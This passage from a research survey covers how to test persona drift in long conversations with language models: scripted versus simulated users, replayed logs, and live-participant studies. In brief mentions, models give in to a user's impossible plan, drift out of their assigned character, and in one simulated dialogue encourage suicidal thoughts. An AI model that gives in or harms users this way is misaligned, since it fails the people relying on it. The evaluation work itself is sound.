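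People can also shift a model's stated opinions. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people and instructed GPT-4o to argue against their views on a controversial subject. After at least ten minutes of debate, GPT-4o's position had moved an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale, or 1.5 when it had personal details about the participant. The participants' own opinions moved about 0.9 points, hardly more than the 0.75 among people who only read an opposing statement.

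GPT-4o's shift toward the participants' views may overstate their influence. Its starting position came from its instructions, so if those lost their effect and it returned to a more neutral default, it would also seem to move toward the participant. The comparison group had no conversation with GPT-4o, so the model's position there counts as unchanged by definition. A debate of the same length with a partner who expressed no opinion would help distinguish persuasion from the instructions losing their effect.

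Models do accommodate their partners, and removing this effect from every drift score would be a mistake. Whether accommodation is a fault depends on the persona. A model playing a museum guide is right to use simpler words with a child, but wrong to switch to English with a visitor if it was told to speak only French. Researchers should separate out the partner's influence when testing whether a model forgets its instructions, but leave it in when estimating what users will encounter.

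Simulated partners often change the model being tested more than real users do. Xing and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 600 real conversations from WildChat, presented as if it had taken part in them, and then had it fill in the personality questionnaire. Its scores for emotional stability varied about a third as much as they had after the simulated conversations, and its scores for the other traits also varied less. Its extraversion still tended to match the user's, but GPT-4o mini had also estimated the users' personalities from the same transcripts, so the match may partly reflect one model reading the same text twice.

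When two copies of a model talk to each other, both can adapt quickly, so each keeps responding to a partner that is also changing. The people who debated GPT-4o barely changed their opinions, and ChatGPT's users adapted to it only half as much as it adapted to them. On this evidence, a partner with a moderate personality that stays fairly steady is closer to a human user than a second copy of the tested model or an exaggerated cynic.

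## Fixed user messages and adaptive ones compared

A conversation partner behaves most consistently when researchers write all its messages before the conversation begins. It then can't pick up the tested model's habits or start giving advice, but it also can't answer a question that nobody expected. Some designs fix part of each message and leave the rest open, which puts them between a full script and a simulated user who is free to write anything.

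| Design | What the researchers settle in advance | What depends on the tested model's reply | Example for a museum visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Every word | Nothing | "where are the dutch paintings" |
| Template with slots | The sentence and its place in the conversation | The name or number in the slot | "who painted [last work mentioned]" |
| Staged agenda | What the user has to raise or do at each stage | The wording, and sometimes the order | In round 5, ask for a joke about a painting |
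| Free adaptive partner | A role, a goal and a style | Everything else | "You have an hour to spare and like Dutch art" |

In the notation of the first section, a script makes the partner's message $u_t$ a constant. A template makes it a simple function of the last reply, $u_t = f_t(v_{t-1})$. An agenda adds an aim $a_t$ for each round, so that

$$u_t \sim P(\cdot \mid a_t, c_P, H_{t-1}),$$

and a free partner has no such aim.

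*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), which reviews ways of testing systems that analyse data tables, cites agenda-based simulated users from 2007. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues use an agenda for the learner who presses for a choice of course. Claude Sonnet 5 writes the learner's messages in conversations of at most six turns, and another model checks whether repeated conversations cover all the agenda's aims. This check matters because an agenda allows a fair comparison only if the simulated partner carries it out.

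### When a fixed answer no longer fits

Suppose a museum wants its chatbot to sound formal. In a pilot conversation, a visitor with an hour to spare asks what to see. The chatbot offers a route through the Dutch rooms or one through the Egyptian rooms and asks whether to describe one. The visitor writes "yes, the second one".

The researchers save the visitor's messages and send them to a different model, which replies to the question about the spare hour by asking whether the visitor is bringing children. The next saved message is still "yes, the second one", which doesn't answer that question.

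The model might reply with a clarifying question, or it might reply as if a second child were coming along. In the second case, it may switch to short, playful sentences about mummies, and a judge will record a loss of formality. A human guide might well speak to a child the same way, so the lower score is poor evidence that the model's instructions have stopped influencing its replies.

A template can't fix this message, because the reply contains no second option to put in the slot. With an agenda, the visitor can answer the question about children and then ask for the Egyptian route. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* describes a compromise in which a model rewords only the messages that no longer fit. The model must express every one of the original user's requests and add none, and it may answer questions only from information that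 the researchers have collected about the user. This last rule prevents it from inventing facts, but if the information doesn't mention children, the simulated visitor can't say whether she is bringing any.

### What each side gets right

With a script, every model receives the same user messages. Researchers can check them all beforehand, or change a single one to see what difference it makes. They can also run the same script on future models, whereas a simulated user is hard to rebuild once the developer of its underlying model withdraws that model. Scripted messages also don't change in response to the tested model, so if its replies turn mystical, the user messages won't become more mystical in turn.

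Researchers can avoid most misfits by writing self-contained messages. "Tell me about the Rosetta Stone" makes sense after almost any reply.

However, a fixed message may suit one model's conversation better than another's. Suppose model X has just given the ticket price and model Y has left it out. If the next scripted message is "how much is a ticket", the question is natural in Y's conversation, but in X's the visitor seems to have ignored the last answer. Such misfits can create a false difference between models. If the script fits 95% of X's replies and 70% of Y's, and each misfit lowers the persona score by 0.2, Y will score 0.05 lower on average even if it keeps to its persona just as well as X.

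Users also react to mistakes. If a chatbot that should speak French answers in English, one user might complain and get it to switch back. Another might start writing in English too, and the chatbot may never return to French. A script written in advance contains neither reaction, so it can't show whether a lapse would be corrected or get worse.

Adaptive tests can give quite repeatable results even though the messages vary. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), simulated users trained on volunteers' conversations talked to 16 role-playing models, and the researchers ran the whole test twice. The overall rankings from the two runs had a correlation of 0.988.

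Changing the simulated user can still change the result. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, normally uses Claude Opus 4.6 as both the simulated user and the judge in its conversations. When GPT-5.4 replaced it in both roles, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 65.8% to 34.2%, and it dropped from second place to last among three models. Because the user and the judge changed together, it is unclear which was responsible. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in first place, but by only 2.6 points. The percentages suggest there were 38 tasks, so that lead would be a single task.

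### TurnFlow's adaptive user

*TurnFlow* compares fixed and adaptive designs directly. Its 490 scenarios test whether a model keeps track of a user's requirements as they change, conflict or pile up. In one, a user who makes candles alone at home for $800 to $1,000 a month considers a deal with a chain of shops. The deal grows to include wholesale volumes, insurance, late payment and weekend demonstrations, and then the user asks for a timeline. To pass, the model has to point out that one person can't do all this. One model told the user not to accept the terms but still offered a step-by-step timeline.

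An adaptive partner called BRIDGE plays the user. It writes each message in three steps:

1. A language model reads the tested model's reply. It records what the reply did and asked, which requirements it met or broke, and how tense the conversation has become.
2. Fixed rules choose the user's next action. In a set order of priority, they consider options such as correcting the model, supplying missing information, exposing a contradiction, adding a constraint or closing the topic.
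3. A language model turns the chosen action into a message that suits the user's persona.

Two replies that have the same effect on the scenario lead to the same user action, even if one is curt and the other long-winded. BRIDGE counts as a staged agenda because each scenario also sets the order in which the user reveals facts and constraints.

One comparison tested BRIDGE against two simpler partners on 40 scenarios, using the same language model for all three. A conversation succeeded if the partner revealed the necessary facts, asked the final question at the right point and didn't give away the answer or contradict the scenario. A free partner that knew the whole scenario succeeded in 3 conversations. A partner with an action planned for every turn, but no rules for responding to the replies, succeeded in 14. BRIDGE succeeded in 35.

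The simpler partners failed, for example, in a scenario where the user has to mention a call at 4:30 pm and leaving the office at 4:15 that day, then ask for a weekly plan. The free partner let the conversation wind down without asking for the plan. The partner with planned actions asked for it but never mentioned leaving at 4:15, so the tested model had no conflict to find.

These counts measure how faithfully a partner carries out the test, which is different from how closely it resembles a person. Real users also forget to say when they leave the office. But the rules probably make the partner less dependent on its underlying language model, since replacing BRIDGE's model changed each tested model's pass rate by no more than four percentage points on 100 scenarios.

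The researchers then ran 200 matched cases in four ways, using scenarios from the benchmark's original version.

| Method | What the tested model received | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Final-turn answering | A finished dialogue, for which it wrote only the last reply | 32.5% |
| Replay | Frozen user messages from an earlier conversation with the same model or another | 35.0% |
| BRIDGE | Messages that responded to its own replies | 36.5% |
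| Fixed disclosure | Template messages that stated the scenario's facts | 43.5% |

Replay and BRIDGE differ by three cases, which could easily be chance. Fixed disclosure produced 14 more passes than BRIDGE. That difference would be convincing if 14 cases had improved and none had got worse, but much less so if 50 had improved and 36 had got worse.

*TurnFlow* plausibly attributes the higher rate to the templates stating every fact plainly, while a simulated user may omit one or mention it at an awkward moment. A script can therefore make a test easier. A model might also stay in character more easily with tidy scripted messages than with the rambling ones people write.

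### Swapping one model's user for another's

A further experiment suggests that replay can change whether a model passes, although these averages make it look like a harmless substitute for an adaptive partner. The researchers took scenarios in which one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with BRIDGE. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, it passed in 45.8% of cases. When the passing model received those from the failing model's conversation, it failed in 54.2% of cases. When a model received user messages from one of its own earlier conversations, the verdict changed in only 3.6% of cases.

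Averages can hide this effect, because frozen messages help in some cases and hurt in others.

User messages probably contain hints of the replies that prompted them. If the passing model asked the candle maker about her working hours, the user may have written "about 50 a week, i'm exhausted". In a replay, the failing model gets this fact without asking. Even "i know you think it's risky, but" would reveal to the next model that somebody has seen a risk.

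The effect was larger when the tested model also received the other model's replies and wrote only the final answer. The verdict on the tested model then changed to match the other model's in 62.5% of cases where the other model had passed and 60.4% of cases where it had failed. The verdict never changed when the dialogue was the tested model's own.

The way the researchers selected the cases makes these figures harder to interpret. They used only pairs with opposite verdicts, and since a verdict is either a pass or a fail, any change counts as a move towards the other model's verdict. Cases on which two models disagree are also more likely to be borderline, so some verdicts might change in any new conversation. The 3.6% figure rules this out only if the runs with a model's own messages included equally borderline cases.

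Researchers could check this by taking user messages from a third model that had received the same verdict as the tested one. If the verdict still changed often, any other model's user messages would be disruptive, whether that model had passed or failed. The percentages are consistent with 48 pairs in each direction, which would give each a margin of error of about 14 points. Still, the gap between 3.6% and roughly half is too wide to assume that one model's frozen user messages test another neutrally.

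*TurnFlow* scores tasks, not persona. The candle maker's scenario comes closest to a test of character, because a model can recognise the problem and then give in to the user. But a model can give in and still keep its persona's style, for example by accepting an impossible plan in a formal voice. The experiment doesn't measure how strongly frozen turns affect a persona score, but they could plausibly influence it through style. If the original model joked and the simulated user began to joke back, the frozen messages would include the user's jokes, and the next model might joke too, because models tend to match the style of what they read.

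### Instructions revealed piece by piece

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user reveals a request gradually. One of their problems is to work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. They split this problem into five pieces, beginning with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

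GPT-4o mini played the user, with access to all the pieces and the conversation so far. It revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted best and rewording it slightly. If the tested model asked about melting, the next message could give the melting rate. The content is fixed, but its order and wording can depend on the replies, so *TurnFlow* isn't quite right to class this design as one that doesn't react to the tested model.

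The study covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations. Models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces than when they received it all at once. In the conference version, Laban and colleagues (2026) report that models kept 95.1% of their original score when all the pieces came as a list in one message, so rewording the instruction explains little of the drop.

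To separate ability from consistency, they ran each instruction ten times. From the set of scores $S$, they computed

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. $A$ is roughly the best a model can do, and $U$ is the gap between its good and bad runs. Revealing the instruction in pieces lowered $A$ by 16% on average but more than doubled $U$, to about 50 points out of 100.

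Scores fell even without an adaptive partner. In two of the tasks, writing a caption for a table and summarising documents, no model played the user, so the messages were close to a script. Average scores across the tested models fell by about a third, from 36 to 24 for captions and from 22 to 14 for summaries.

Laban and colleagues also tried to reduce the variation by setting the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero for both sides. GPT-4o's good and bad runs still differed by 29.7 points, compared with 2.8 when it received the whole instruction in one message. Even at temperature zero, a model's output isn't perfectly repeatable, and one different word early on can change the rest of a conversation, so an adaptive partner is still less repeatable than a script.

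Reminding GPT-4o of all the pieces of the instruction at the end raised its average score on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it received the original instruction. Its earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation and probably continued to influence it. A model that has slipped out of character may also have trouble recovering, even after a reminder.

Translation was an exception. Two models did about as well when they received a document two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, probably because they could translate each part separately. A drift test of self-contained requests might likewise miss changes that occur when each reply has to build on earlier ones.

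Laban and colleagues think their figures underestimate how often models get lost with real users, since their simulated user always ends up supplying all the information the model needs. But the simulated user rarely corrected a wrong answer. A real person who asked about snowballs and got an answer based on a made-up melting rate would often object, and the objection could help the model recover.

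All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *TurnFlow* is the nearest check on newer ones. It took 320 cases that four models had consistently failed in conversation and put everything the user had said into a single prompt. The models then passed half of them. They passed 81% of the cases about keeping track of changing facts, but only 1 of the 64 where later requests distracted from an unsolved problem with the original plan. Of the 22 cases in that last category that they had consistently passed in conversation, they passed only 3 as a single prompt. Newer models thus still fail in conversation at some tasks they can otherwise do, but the conversation format doesn't explain every failure.

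*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a mismatch between what the user intends and what the model takes them to intend. If that is correct, a simulated partner that clears up misunderstandings should prevent part of the drop in performance, but a fixed script can't test this.

### Choosing a design for a drift question

To compare how well several models keep the same persona, researchers can start with a script of user messages. Each message should make sense after almost any reply, and researchers need several scripts because one may happen to suit a particular model. Each model should also see its own earlier replies. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), a platform for testing programs that choose which model answers each message, has one track in which the recorded replies stay in the history whichever model the program picks. The platform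 can then look up ratings prepared in advance, but in a drift test this setup would keep a model's first lapse from affecting its later replies. A separate track uses a simulated user who responds to the chosen model's actual reply.

A completely frozen history suits a study of how models behave once a conversation has become strange, because every model starts from the same point. But it can't show whether a model would have reached that point by itself.

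For studying how a model responds to pressure, an agenda like the learner's is usually better than a script. It might require the simulated user to flatter the model in round 4 and demand a favour in round 8. Researchers can also add a rule for how the user responds to lapses. With the chatbot that should speak French, the user might object the first time it answers in English, which would show whether one complaint is enough to restore the persona.

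It is harder to establish whether the user and the model drive each other's drift. Researchers could let a model talk to an adaptive partner, save the partner's messages and send them to a fresh copy of the same model. If the fresh copy's persona score falls just as far, the partner didn't need to respond to that copy to make it drift. The saved messages may still contain effects of the original drift, such as jokes the partner wrote only because the first copy had started joking. A script written in advance would show how far the model drifts without those effects.

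To estimate what users will encounter, researchers need a simulated partner that responds as users do, and they should check that it actually reacts to the model's behavior. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) does this for coding agents by replaying recorded sessions with two versions of an agent, one instructed to repeat the actions that the real user objected to and the other instructed to avoid them. If a simulated user is equally satisfied with both, it isn't reacting to what the agent does. A drift study could run the same check with one version of the museum chatbot that stays formal and another that deliberately switches to slang in round 10. If the simulated visitor's next messages were much the same in both conversations, an adaptive partner would offer little advantage over a script.

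## Reusing recorded human conversations

Logs of real conversations contain messages that a person wrote for their own reasons, which scripts and simulated users can't provide. But the person wrote them to one particular model. To test a different model with the log, researchers can have it reply with the full log as context, resend the person's messages to it, or have a simulator re-enact the person.

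### One log, three procedures

Suppose a tenant asked model X for a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. X wrote a furious letter that threatened court action, and the tenant replied "too angry, he's actually ok". X softened the letter and asked how long the boiler had been off. The tenant wrote "three weeks", X added that, and the tenant asked for a second letter to the letting agency. Researchers now want to know whether model Y stays calm and courteous throughout such a conversation.

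If Y answers from the full log, it receives everything that the tenant and X wrote and produces only the reply that the researchers want to measure. All the tenant's messages still make sense, because the replies they answer are still there. But X's replies may be unlike what Y would write. The furious letter is presented to Y as its own work, so Y may continue in that voice, even if it would never have written such a letter. Each further round adds another of X's replies that is presented to Y as its own.

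*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure without modification. Each candidate model writes one reply at each of 300 points in conversations by 90 people, and a judge model predicts how satisfied the person in that conversation would be. Every candidate gets the same history at each point, but the design can't show how the person would have adapted over several rounds.

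If the researchers instead resend the tenant's messages and let Y write every reply, the history contains Y's own replies. Y's first letter is polite, but the tenant's next message still calls it "too angry", so Y apologises and writes a grovelling one. Y doesn't ask about dates, so it takes "three weeks" as a deadline for the landlord. The request for a second letter makes sense again, but the grovelling first letter is still in the history and may affect the second. If each message has a 95% chance of fitting, the chance that every message so far has fitted is about 60% after 10 rounds and 8% after 50. *TurnFlow* used the same procedure, with a simulated user in place of the tenant, to produce its swapped user messages, which changed about half of the verdicts.

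In a re-enactment, the simulator infers from the log that the tenant wants the boiler fixed without a quarrel and knows it has been off for three weeks. The simulated tenant therefore has no reason to complain about Y's polite letter, and can say when the boiler stopped working if Y asks. But the log contains no evidence of what the tenant would think if Y suggested withholding the rent. The further Y's conversation moves from X's, the more of the tenant's side the simulator has to invent.

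### Judging one model from another's data

A shop can't learn how a new sales assistant would do just by watching recordings of the old one, because the customers were reacting to the old one. A "policy" is a system's way of choosing what to do, and statisticians call trying to judge a new policy from records of an old one *off-policy evaluation*.

In principle there is an exact correction. Researchers can weight each recorded conversation by how likely Y was to write the recorded replies compared with X. In the notation of the first section, leaving out the private contexts,

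$$D_{Y,P}(t) = \mathbb{E}_{H_t \sim (X,P)}\left[f(v_t)\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{Y(v_i \mid H_{i-1}, u_i)}{X(v_i \mid H_{i-1}, u_i)}\right].$$

If Y was half as likely as X to write each reply, the weight falls to about one in a million after 20 rounds. For long replies, Y would usually be far less than half as likely, so a few conversations would receive almost all the weight and the estimate would be useless. Without the weights, a test that uses full logs measures how Y behaves in conversations that X helped to create.

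The description of the person can introduce the same problem into a re-enactment. *Controllable User Simulation* gives the example of an agent that recommends one of two products. Customers buy the good one 80% of the time when it is recommended, and the bad one 20%. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Suppose researchers label every finished conversation by its outcome, train a simulator to act out the label, and draw labels in the recorded proportions. A new agent that always recommends the good product should sell to 80% of customers, but with this simulator it sells to 50%, because the label fixed the outcome before the agent acted.

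A label such as "easily frustrated" has the same flaw if the old agent's bad answers caused the frustration. The paper proves that the resulting error can compound. If every round contributes at least $\eta$ to the uncertainty, the variance of the correction that the simulated dialogues would need is at least

$$(1+\eta)^T - 1$$

after $T$ rounds. With $\eta = 0.1$, that is 1.6 after 10 rounds and about 300 after 60. The paper also argues that testing a new agent guarantees such a contribution in every round. This is too strong, since a new agent may differ from the old one only in ways that have nothing to do with the label.

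One remedy is to describe the person only by what was true before the conversation and add rules for how they react. For example, the simulated customer could start with little patience and become frustrated only if the tested agent gives bad answers.

### ContextEcho's coding sessions

Ding and colleagues let models answer from full logs on a much larger scale. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions with coding agents, 32 from Anthropic's Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI. The sessions contain 12,210 user turns in total, with between 28 and 2,484 in each. Most are software work, though eight are research or manuscript writing. Across 42 of the 57 sessions, the agents underwent *compaction* 169 times, which replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space.

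The comparison between models uses one session from Claude Code. The researchers forked it at 12 positions between steps 100 and 8,800, mostly shortly before or after a compaction. On each fork, they told the model to set the coding aside and asked it 25 short questions. The main results use the five that relate to coding, such as "Do you ever get tired of helping with bugs?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers from 0 (an unhedged personal claim) to 3 (a fully assistant-like answer). The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

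Of the 23 models, from ten developers, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. One of these, Kimi K2.6, had the largest gap (1.00), but the researchers tested it at only one position. For the others, the gap ranged from −0.15 to 0.83, and each figure averages 60 pairs of answers. Some examples:

| Model | Score after filler | Score after the real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
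| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A small gap doesn't mean that a model sounds like an assistant. Opus 4.1 hardly changed, but it already gave personal answers after filler, so it couldn't drop much further. GPT-4o is among the 17 models that dropped, yet after the real session it still sounded more like an assistant than most other models did after filler.

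In a finer test of four Anthropic models, the change came early in three. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one step of the session, Haiku 4.5 reached 0.64 by step 5, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.68 by step 25. Opus 4.1 showed no clear gap in 1,500 steps. Across all 57 sessions, which tested Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly.

Compaction did not reliably reset it. Over the 169 compactions, the gap changed by −0.03 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.02.

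The models received only a small part of these very long sessions. Each probe followed about 30,000 characters of context, or perhaps 5,000 words. If the steps of the main session averaged even 100 characters, that would cover 300 of its 9,643 steps. A probe at step 8,800 therefore tests a model that has read only the recent steps. This also weakens the compaction result. If the model receives about the same amount of text before and after a compaction, the test can't show what happens when a live agent suddenly has much less to read.

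Ding and colleagues repeated the measurement with uncut sessions, and the gap changed by only 0.01 from beginning to end. But the interval around that change runs from −0.17 to 0.18, and the average gap for Sonnet 5 was about 0.17. The check therefore can't rule out that the gap doubled over a session or disappeared.

### Whether this is drift

The strongest evidence against a gradual process is that shuffled and unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the real one in the controls from the first section. The differences were below 0.02 points, and their intervals included zero.

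The filler may not be neutral either. In another control, answers after a real session scored 0.20 points lower than answers after nonsense text, and 0.68 points lower than answers with apparently no earlier conversation. If both figures rest on the same real-session answers, the nonsense text lowered the score by 0.48 points, more than the further drop from the coding content. Ding and colleagues compare models by their gap to filler, which is the right choice for isolating the effect of the content, but a user who compares the end of a session with a fresh chat would notice the 0.68-point difference.

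The main session was recorded with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so at most one of the 23 models had written the assistant's side. The others were reading another model's replies as their own and may have imitated Claude's manner. Consistent with this, Claude Code sessions produced about twice the gap of Codex sessions in the same tested model, though the people and their tasks differed too. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether these models would change in the same way over sessions of their own. An easier first check would be to rewrite the recorded replies in a flat, impersonal style and leave the code and the human messages unchanged. If the gap disappeared, imitation would be the likely cause.

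A short interruption partly undid the change. Inserting a brief exchange about converting units, either just before the questions or some way earlier, raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.00. Reminding the model that it was an AI without preferences and showing it an example of a terse answer raised the score to 2.91. The unit conversions had nothing to do with character, so the models seem to take much of their tone from nearby text.

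The size of the gap also depends on the judge. With Sonnet 5 as the tested model, five judges from different model families gave average gaps between −0.12 and 0.17, with the highest from the main judge. The order of the models is more reliable, since every judge placed Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 above Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Newer models still differ widely, and the main judge gave Claude Opus 5 a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 Astra a gap of 0.01. In a test that needed no judge, Sonnet 4.6 was asked for a single command and nothing else, and it typically wrote seven to nine times as much after a real session as after filler.

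The narrow finding therefore holds for many models. After reading real coding work, they describe themselves in more personal terms and follow a requested format less strictly. They still give assistant-like answers to questions such as "Are you a person?" The change counts as drift under the broad definition used here, but it is better described as an effect of context because it can appear after one step and persists after shuffling.

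This finding seems to conflict with the Assistant Axis experiment, in which coding conversations kept models in their normal range. Both results can be right, because Lu and colleagues measured the replies to coding requests, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask personal questions. The two studies also used different measures. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the assistant end of the axis, its internal activity moved as intended, but its answers became no more assistant-like.

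### Re-enacting the person

In a re-enactment, the tested model writes its own side of the conversation and still gets sensible replies. In *SWE-WhatIf*, language models read a recorded coding session and list what the person wanted, what would satisfy each wish and what led the person to raise it. For the boiler log, the list might include an objection to threats, which applies only if the letter contains one. After each reply from the tested model, the simulator checks which wishes have been satisfied and which conditions now apply, then writes the next message in the person's style.

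*SWE-WhatIf* first tested how well its simulator imitated people in 89 real sessions. At each point where the person had written something, the simulator wrote its own version, and a judge model rated the similarity from 0 to 100. The simulator scored 53.2. *SWE-Together*, a rival that sends the recorded messages in their original order but can choose when to send them, scored 51.3. When the simulators wrote three messages in a row, building on their own earlier ones, the scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4. The imitation got worse within three messages even though the agent's replies still came from the recording.

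They then ran the check described in the previous section, with one agent that avoided whatever the person had objected to and another that repeated it. Each replay's score was the share of goals that the agent met, multiplied by

$$\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{sim}}+1},$$

where the two $n$'s count the follow-up messages from the real and the simulated user. An agent that needs less steering therefore scores higher. The more considerate agent won 66.3% of comparisons with *SWE-WhatIf*, and between 50.6% and 55.6% with three other simulators, where 50% would be chance.

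In 96.1% of its replays, *SWE-Together* at least once let the agent continue where the real person had intervened, mostly because no recorded message still fitted. *SWE-WhatIf* did this in only 5.6% of its replays, but in 52.2% it asked for work that the person had never requested. Sixteen developers also read re-enactments of up to three turns from their own sessions. They marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

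For a study of persona, the most serious limitation is that the simulated user ignores anything that the recorded person never encountered. If the tested model turns sarcastic in round 40 and the recorded model never did, the simulated user continues as if nothing had happened.

### Would anyone notice a bad re-enactment?

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* tests whether measures of simulator quality detect known faults. The researchers used a simulator to re-enact real sessions, then repeated the re-enactments with one of ten deliberate faults, such as pursuing a different goal, dropping a requirement, approving broken work or favouring one agent. Three earlier sets of measures detected six, five and six of the faults. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had chosen both the faults and the measures.

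Detecting a fault here means that faulty replays score lower on average, but individual replays are much harder to sort. For faults that affect a single user's goals, requirements or manner, the best of the new measures ranked a sound replay above a faulty one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This may be enough to compare two simulators over hundreds of sessions, but not to remove bad dialogues one by one.

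One fault turned the person's complaints about the original agent into a permanent trait, which is the labelling mistake that *Controllable User Simulation* warns about. The simulated user therefore stayed critical even when the new agent did well. Another fault ended conversations too early. This did not lower scores on measures that compare simulated users with real ones as a group, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than real people did, and shortening its conversations made them look more realistic.

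The researchers then compared six simulators on 351 sessions by 348 people in 23 languages. None was best at everything, and imitating a person more closely didn't necessarily make a simulator better for testing agents. A simulator built on GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest for staying true to individual people, at 84 out of 100, but only 42 for ranking agents as real users would. The simulator from *SimulatorArena* scored 74 and 57 on the same two measures.

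One of their examples shows how hard it is to define staying true to a person. A beginner wanted to start a YouTube channel and, after rejecting an earlier suggestion, liked the agent's idea of "Alternate History and Future Worlds". In the re-enactment, with a different agent, the simulated user chose a channel about digital mysteries. Two earlier measures gave this full marks, while the new one counted it as a major departure from the person's goal. But the real person seems to have got the topic from the original agent, and might well have chosen something else if offered other ideas. The new measure may therefore wrongly count the original agent's influence as a fixed wish of the person's.

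These re-enactments also stopped after 30 user messages, whereas a tenth of the people in the set of longer source sessions had written more than about 65 messages. There is little evidence so far on whether a re-enacted person remains recognisable in conversations as long as those that interest drift researchers.

### Consent, redaction and selection

People who donate a log may reveal their employer, their passwords or their colleagues' names. Ding and colleagues obtained written consent for each donation and used a program to replace names, email addresses, access keys and similar details with placeholders. They admit that their final search for known names can't prove that no other private details remain. They promise to remove a session if its donor withdraws, but they can't recall copies that others have already downloaded. They did not seek review by an ethics board, arguing that they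 study the model and not the donors. That argument is reasonable for the models' answers but weaker for transcripts that contain the donors' own words.

Re-enactment also raises a question of consent, because it produces a working imitation of someone who may have agreed only to publish a log. The *SWE-WhatIf* study had approval from a university ethics board. Participants' credentials and identifying details were replaced on their own computers before any upload, and the researchers deleted the sessions and the simulators built from them afterwards. They warn that others could use such a simulator to imitate a person without that person's knowledge.

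The people in these logs are also an unusual group. The public sessions in *SWE-WhatIf* come from developers who chose to publish them, many of them early adopters who work on open-source code. *SWE-WhatIf* could use only sessions that a new agent could redo and in which the person had objected to something, which left 65 of the 109 in one collection. The donors to *ContextEcho* come disproportionately from one professional network. Wang and colleagues paid their participants, many of them students, about 8 to 10 yuan per conversation.

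Long logs have their own bias because they come from people who kept talking. If someone quits at round 20 because they dislike how the model has changed, there are no later rounds to study. People are probably also least willing to donate their most private conversations, yet in the Assistant Axis experiment, therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved models furthest from their usual character.

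## Long conversations with paid participants

The people in recorded logs were talking to some other model, and few of them stayed for long. Researchers who want long conversations between people and the model they are testing therefore have to recruit and pay participants. A live participant can respond to anything the model writes, including a lapse that no script or simulator prompt anticipated. Participants also get bored, and may then write shorter messages or change the subject.

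Real stakes are harder to arrange. A participant told to return an air purifier doesn't own one and loses nothing if the return fails. Someone with a letter they actually need to write will care more about the result, but if every participant brings their own task, the conversations are harder to compare.

### Running the study

Researchers usually recruit through platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, but these don't reach everyone. Prolific was of limited use in Nigeria, so Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants there through other participants.

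Dou and colleagues report that random mathematics problems and writing topics lead to shallow conversations, so they let participants choose from a list. Participants who were writing a document first had to answer at least six questions about what it should contain.

Participants also tend to talk for about as long as a study requires and little more. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day. A drift study that needs 50 rounds will therefore have to require them, which keeps people in the conversation after they would normally have left. One remedy is a button that participants press when they would have liked to stop, so that researchers can analyse the rounds after that point separately.

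Participants in that four-week trial received \$100 for completing it, while Dou and colleagues paid \$20 an hour. Even with the completion payment, only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the trial were in the final sample. As with recorded logs, the people who left may have been the ones who disliked the chatbot's behaviour.

Participants may also paste in text from a language model, in which case the human side of the conversation is simulated too. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 check each conversation for careless role-playing and the follow-up survey for answers that looked AI-generated. One of the researchers also judged 51 conversations. GPT-5 accepted 36 of these, 34 of which were good, and wrongly rejected six others. Researchers need to check the chat messages for pasted text too. They could record typing times or disable pasting, though a determined participant can still retype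 a model's answer.

A filter like this can change the result. A participant who misunderstands the task looks much like one who isn't trying, so the filter may remove both and leave a sample of unusually competent customers.

Participants need more protection when the subject is distressing. Fang and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics board, gave participants mental-health resources in the consent form and after every survey, and monitored daily use for extremes. In a drift study, the model's replies could themselves cause harm. Because the user in the Assistant Axis dialogue was simulated, researchers could let it run until the model encouraged suicidal thoughts. With a real person, they would have to intervene much earlier, so live studies will provide the least evidence about the most dangerous drift.

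### People and simulators on the same tasks

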